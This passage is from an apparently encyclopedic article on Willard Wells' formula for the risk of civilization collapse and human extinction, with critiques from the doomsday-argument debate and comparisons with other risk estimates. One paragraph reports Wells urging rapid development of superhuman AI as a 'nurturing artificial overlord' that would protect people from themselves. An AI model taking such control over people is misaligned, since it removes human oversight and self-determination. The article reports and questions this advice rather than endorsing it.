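Wells did not propose causing a collapse. He thought that people would eventually have to leave Earth, but that space colonies would come too late for the immediate danger. He also doubted that prevention would work. Governments could in principle slow technological progress to a safe pace, but he thought voters in a democracy would never accept it. An agency that built safeguards against each hazard might succeed for a while, then grow complacent as the world became more complex and new kinds of failure became possible.

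Wells' remaining option was survival colonies, each with at least 100 members so that it could continue the species if it found no other survivors. The members should include a medic, a midwife, an engineer who could rig up a radio transmitter, and healthy young people who were not closely related. One possible site was the far south, where the cold ocean would moderate global warming and atmospheric circulation would keep out most fallout from a northern nuclear war. A cheaper option was an airtight city building with filtered air. No colony could prepare for everything, so he advised each to gamble on preparing for the hazards that suited its resources, and to recruit rich people who could pay for the equipment.

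Colonies of this kind would not lengthen civilization's half-life, but they would help the species by turning some extinctions into collapses. In the reconstruction above, if colonies prevented half of the extinctions that would otherwise occur, the long-run risk of extinction would fall from 33% to 17%. They would help most in disasters where isolation protects people, such as a pandemic. In a worldwide famine, a few hundred extra survivors would make little difference. A commentator at Beliefnet, a website on religion and spirituality, objected to the later book's version of the plan on moral grounds, arguing that bunkers for the rich would make nuclear war less unpleasant for the people most likely to start one.

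According to the Lifeboat Foundation's announcement (2015), Wells also argued in the later book for developing friendly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He hoped it would be a "nurturing artificial overlord" that would protect people from themselves. He admitted that it might turn out less friendly than hoped, but considered the alternative an unacceptable risk.

This advice is hard to derive from his formula, in which faster technological progress means more exposure per year and a shorter half-life. Hurrying toward superhuman AI makes sense only if the AI would permanently reduce the danger by more than the rush had added. The formula can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because it treats all progress as the same kind of exposure and has no term for a technology that makes the others safer.

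## Objections from the doomsday debate and comparison with other estimates

Most critics of the doomsday argument had Gott or Leslie in mind and did not discuss Wells. Several of their objections also apply to his formula, the first being that the forecast depends on what the forecaster chooses to count.

### Years, births or exposure

*The doomsday calculation* (Poundstone, 2019), a popular book about the debate, gives 760 years as the standard answer to how long humanity has left. About 100 billion people have been born so far, and at the current rate another 100 billion births will take 760 years. The table compares this with other measures. The third row is a reconstruction that assumes people in the past lived for 25 years on average. The last row is for civilization and the others are for the species.

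| What the forecaster counts | Total so far | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 200,000 | 200,000 years | 0.05% |
| Births | 100 billion | 760 years | 12% |
| People-centuries, unweighted | 25 billion | 300 years | 25% |
| Wells' risk exposure | 9 billion people-centuries | 100 years | 50% |

Forecasts can also look different because they use different confidence levels. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* counts births too, but its estimate of 17,100 years is a 95% upper limit. The same figures give a median of 900 years.

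Every row uses the same formula and the same assumption of ignorance, yet the rows contradict one another. A person who is equally likely to be at any point in humanity's years can't also be equally likely to be at any point in its births, because births are concentrated in recent times. If humanity ended today, the midpoint of its years would be 100,000 years ago, while the midpoint of its births would, by common estimates, be only about 2,000 years ago.

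Sober recounts in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* that Goodman raised a more general form of this problem in 1994. Someone who has no idea how many years a thing will last also has no idea about the square or the square root of that number. For a 50-year-old firm, indifference over years gives a half-life of 50 years, indifference over squared years gives 21, and indifference over square roots of years gives 150. The last two are the cases k = 2 and k = ½ of the general formula [A/(A + F)]^k. The vague 1/T prior can't settle the choice, because it keeps the same form when T is squared.

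Gott replied that some versions of the principle of indifference are valid, including his own principle that we should not regard our position in time as special. But a position can be ordinary by one measure and very unusual by another.

Wells answered such critics by insisting that a forecaster first choose the proper random variable and reference class. This is a good answer for the hazard-rate derivation. If danger is proportional to some activity, the forecaster should count that activity rather than its square. Evidence can show which activity it is, as it does for ships and ocean crossings. But people who agree that danger grows with technology can still disagree about how fast. The forecaster also still needs a prior for the danger per unit of exposure, and indifference over that rate conflicts with indifference over its square.

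The choice of measure also affects which changes would help. The cosmologist Fergus Simpson sees one hopeful possibility if the measure is births. If people came to live almost indefinitely, births could fall so low that a limit on the number of future people would hardly limit how many years humanity lasts. Longer lives would not help in this way under Wells' measure, because it counts the years people live.

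*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) also warns against counting births from a recent landmark. For someone who knows only the geography south of their birthplace, the number of people to the south is a reasonable guide to the number to the north. But if they count only the people between themselves and a nearby landmark, they will wrongly conclude that few people live to the north. Simpson thinks that forecasting an early apocalypse from the small number of births since the invention of nuclear weapons is the same mistake, since every generation can find some landmark in its recent past.

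Wells did not restart his count in 1950, and he singled out that date for a reason besides its being recent. But giving recent years much more weight has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster in 1900 had measured danger by industrial output and believed that output had always grown by 3% a year. The formula would have given civilization a half-life of 23 years and, if the growth continued, about a 2% chance of reaching 2026. Wells could reply that nothing in 1900 could have ended civilization. That seems right, but his top-down method was supposed to avoid such judgments about particular hazards.

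### Bostrom's objections to Gott

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects Gott's version of the doomsday argument, partly because it ignores what people already know. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, imagines a terrorist who has explosives ready to destroy Stonehenge that night, and who therefore shouldn't predict the monument's future from its age. Gott could restrict his rule to cases where the forecaster has no other relevant information, but then he couldn't apply it to humanity, about which people know a great deal. Wells does somewhat better because his measure of exposure uses information about technology and population, but he still leaves out most of what people know about particular dangers and defenses.

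Bostrom also objects that Gott's rule works only for an observer who could not have existed outside the lifetime of the thing being estimated, which he calls the "no-outsider" requirement. The human species meets this requirement if only humans count as observers, but civilization does not, because hunter-gatherers lived before it and, on Wells' forecast, survivors may live after it. Living during civilization is then some evidence that it lasts a long time, as in Caves' critique. This weakens the random-arrival argument more for Wells' gloomy forecast about civilization than for his forecast about the species.

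The hazard-rate derivation avoids this objection because it doesn't involve a random arrival. It also avoids most of Lampton's objection in *Doomsday* (2020) that we can't treat the present as a random draw from the past and future because we have records only of the past. Lampton concludes that the doomsday argument has no predictive power, though he accepts that Bayesian methods apply. The hazard-rate derivation is Bayesian and uses only past survival as evidence. But past records can't guarantee that each unit of exposure will stay equally dangerous.

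Sober's main objection is that assumptions like these are empirical claims and should be tested. Gott's rule implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones. Sober cites evidence assembled by the biologist Leigh Van Valen that, within a taxonomic group, a genus or family is equally likely to go extinct whatever its age. Wells would have to explain why past survival should predict future survival better for civilizations than it does for these groups or for listed companies.

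### Existence as evidence

Poundstone first thought the doomsday argument was "completely nuts" but came to believe that Gott's version contains no error, given its modest assumptions. Critics object most to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which treats a person as a random draw from all humans past and future. Its main rival, the self-indication assumption (SIA), treats a person's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

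Bostrom gives an example of how much SSA can change a probability. Suppose that the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that other evidence gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. A person then takes into account their birth rank of about 60 billion. Under SSA, this rank is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%. Adding SIA multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, because it has 1,000 times as many observers, and the probability of the smaller total returns to 5%.

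Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends this second step, which he credits to Dennis Dieks. He thinks each of us is much more likely to exist if the human race is long-lived. The bibliography *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists a proof that SIA exactly cancels the doomsday argument's shift in probability. But SIA also has strange consequences. If one theory of the universe implies a trillion times as many observers as another, SIA makes it a trillion times as likely before astronomers have made any observations.

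SIA also removes Gott's forecast. Let N be the total number of births and r a person's birth rank. As in the Bayesian derivation, a prior proportional to 1/N combines with SSA to give a posterior proportional to 1/N² for all N above r, which leads to Gott's rule applied to births. SIA multiplies this by N, leaving 1/N. The area under 1/N from r upward is infinite, so it can't be rescaled into a probability distribution.

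Setting an upper limit for N produces a forecast, but the forecast depends on the limit. If N can't exceed 1,000 times r, the chance that future births will at least equal past births is 90%. If the limit is a billion times r, the chance is 97%. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance of the same outcome.

SIA therefore undermines Wells' Bayesian derivation too. One online commenter, after skimming the book, suspected that Wells was using SSA implicitly. This fairly describes the random-arrival and Bayesian derivations, but not the hazard-rate one, which uses only e^(−λM), the probability of surviving past exposure M at a danger of λ per unit. SIA doesn't undermine the hazard-rate forecast, because it leads to the same update. The probability e^(−λM) is also the chance that a civilization lasts long enough to contain people in our position.

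Wells' formula still gives a pessimistic forecast under SIA because the flat prior for λ, expressed as a prior for total exposure, favors short futures before the forecaster considers any evidence. SIA does not change that. A modest change to the prior makes a large difference. Suppose civilization has survived the equivalent of 100 years at today's level of danger. A forecaster starts with a 10% chance that civilization is robust enough to make the danger negligible, and spreads the other 90% evenly over hazard rates from zero to 10% a year. After the update, the chance that the danger is negligible is 53%. Civilization then has a 76% chance of lasting another century at the same level of danger, compared with 50% under Wells' formula.

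### Simpson's attempt to avoid the problem

Simpson claims that his version of the doomsday argument gives the same answer under SSA and SIA. He compares each civilization to an urn containing one ball for each member, numbered in order of birth. Someone pours all the balls into a single large urn and draws one. If there are a million balls, 10,000 of them carry the number 7 if they came from 10,000 civilizations of 100 members, but only ten do if they came from ten civilizations of 100,000. Drawing a 7 therefore favors small civilizations by 1,000 to 1. The ratio would be the same with a billion balls, so SIA's preference for more observers in total makes no difference.

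Simpson then assumes that the sizes of civilizations follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far larger than the rest, and again obtains 1/N². He allows for a threefold error in the estimate of 100 billion past births and assumes 140 million births a year from now on. This gives an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year, a 13% chance of extinction by 2100 and a median remaining lifespan of about 700 years for humanity.

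Simpson's result depends on fixing the total number of observers, which means smaller civilizations must be more numerous. If the number of civilizations is instead fixed at ten, there are ten people with birth rank 7 whether each civilization has 100 members or 100,000, so under SIA a rank of 7 is no evidence about size. Repeating Simpson's Pareto calculation with a fixed number of civilizations gives 1/N, which again yields no forecast. The number of planets that produce intelligent life presumably depends on astronomy and biology, and there is no obvious reason it would be lower if civilizations lasted longer. Simpson's version therefore doesn't give Wells a convincing way around SIA.

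### Agreement with other forecasts

Wells thought other people's forecasts supported his. He compared his estimate of a century for civilization's half-life with Rees' estimate of a 50% chance that a setback would kill billions within 100 years. He compared his 25% long-run risk of extinction with Leslie's 30% over five centuries. He also cited a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median estimate for extinction within a century was 19%. "When independent bottom up and top down analyses agree, people should pay attention!" Wells wrote, but soon afterward he called the closeness of the agreement "purely coincidental" because all the numbers were rough.

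Wells assumed an average population of 9 billion for the comparison with Rees and 10 billion for the comparison with Oxford. Using the higher figure raises his estimated chance of human extinction within a century only from 17% to 18%, so the apparent tuning has little effect on the result.

The weights in his measure of exposure matter much more. Nothing suggests that Wells adjusted them to match anyone else's estimate, but he allowed for a threefold error, which corresponds to a risk between 25% and 75% over the next century if exposure stays steady. Almost any expert seriously worried about civilization would have given an estimate in that range.

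Some of the comparisons also mix different events. Simpson cites Rees' 50% as a probability of human extinction, which would be three times Wells' figure. But Rees was writing about the survival of civilization, so Wells' comparison is better.

More recent forecasts of the total risk are similar. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. His figure includes some outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Extinction of the human species* treats both Ord's figure and the Oxford survey as subjective judgments. People who study these risks also tend to know one another's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

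Estimates for individual hazards vary more. According to the same review, one study estimated that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, but such a war seems unlikely to cause extinction directly. For engineered pandemics, one pair of researchers called the risk of extinction "extremely low," while Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Ord's highest estimate for a single hazard is 1 in 10, for artificial intelligence that does not share human goals. Wells' assumption that extinction is a third as likely as collapse might hold on average, but it can't hold for each of these hazards. The right average depends on which hazards dominate, a question Wells designed his method to avoid.

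Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates the risk from a single hazard, nuclear war. He counts seven close calls between 1950 and 1991, or about one every six years. He adjusts for incidents missing from the record, then multiplies by the chance that a close call leads to nuclear war. If the record includes half of all incidents and 1.1% of them escalate, the hazard rate is 0.38% a year, with a half-life of 184 years. The half-life ranges from 45 years under more pessimistic assumptions to 609 years under more optimistic ones. These figures are for Cold War conditions, and Alfano thinks the hazard has since fallen by a factor of 3 to 10.

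The table compares the forecasts. Alfano's probabilities follow from his three hazard rates, and Wells' come from the reconstruction with a half-life of one century.

| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Collapse or extinction | 100 years | 50% |
| Rees | Setback that kills billions | 100 years | 50% |
| Alfano, Cold War conditions | Nuclear war | 100 years | 11%, 31% or 79% |
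| Wells | Extinction | 100 years | 17% |
| Oxford survey | Extinction | 100 years | 19% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 17% |
| Simpson | Extinction | 2016 to 2100 | 13% |
| Leslie | Extinction | 500 years | 30% |

Alfano acknowledges that his results come mainly from his priors, because the historical record contains so few incidents. Wells' forecast has the same weakness. A reader can challenge Alfano's 1.1% chance of escalation by studying how past crises ended, but it is much harder to know what evidence would change the weight Wells gives to a year of technological progress.

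### How people received the book

Robert Connon Smith reviewed Wells' book for *The Observatory* in 2011 and found it well organized, easy in style and reasonably accessible to general readers. Springer advertised the book with these remarks, which concern its presentation and not the accuracy of its forecasts.

Larry Carter, the emeritus professor of computer science who introduced Wells' 2009 talk in San Diego, said his first reaction to Wells' theories had been, "Oh my God, is this guy a crackpot?" Wells' credentials persuaded him to give the theories a chance, and he became intrigued. Popescu reports that audience members whispered, shook their heads and occasionally snickered, but that the questions afterward were lively. Whitehill, the graduate student who objected to Wells' choice of data, called the talk "nonsense."

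One online critic took a far-fetched scenario in chapter 5 as a sign of the whole book's quality. The commenter who suspected Wells of using SSA called this unfair, because Wells presents such scenarios as arbitrary examples and makes his main case in the first four chapters. The critic replied that those chapters were unconvincing too, but was glad somebody had done the analysis.
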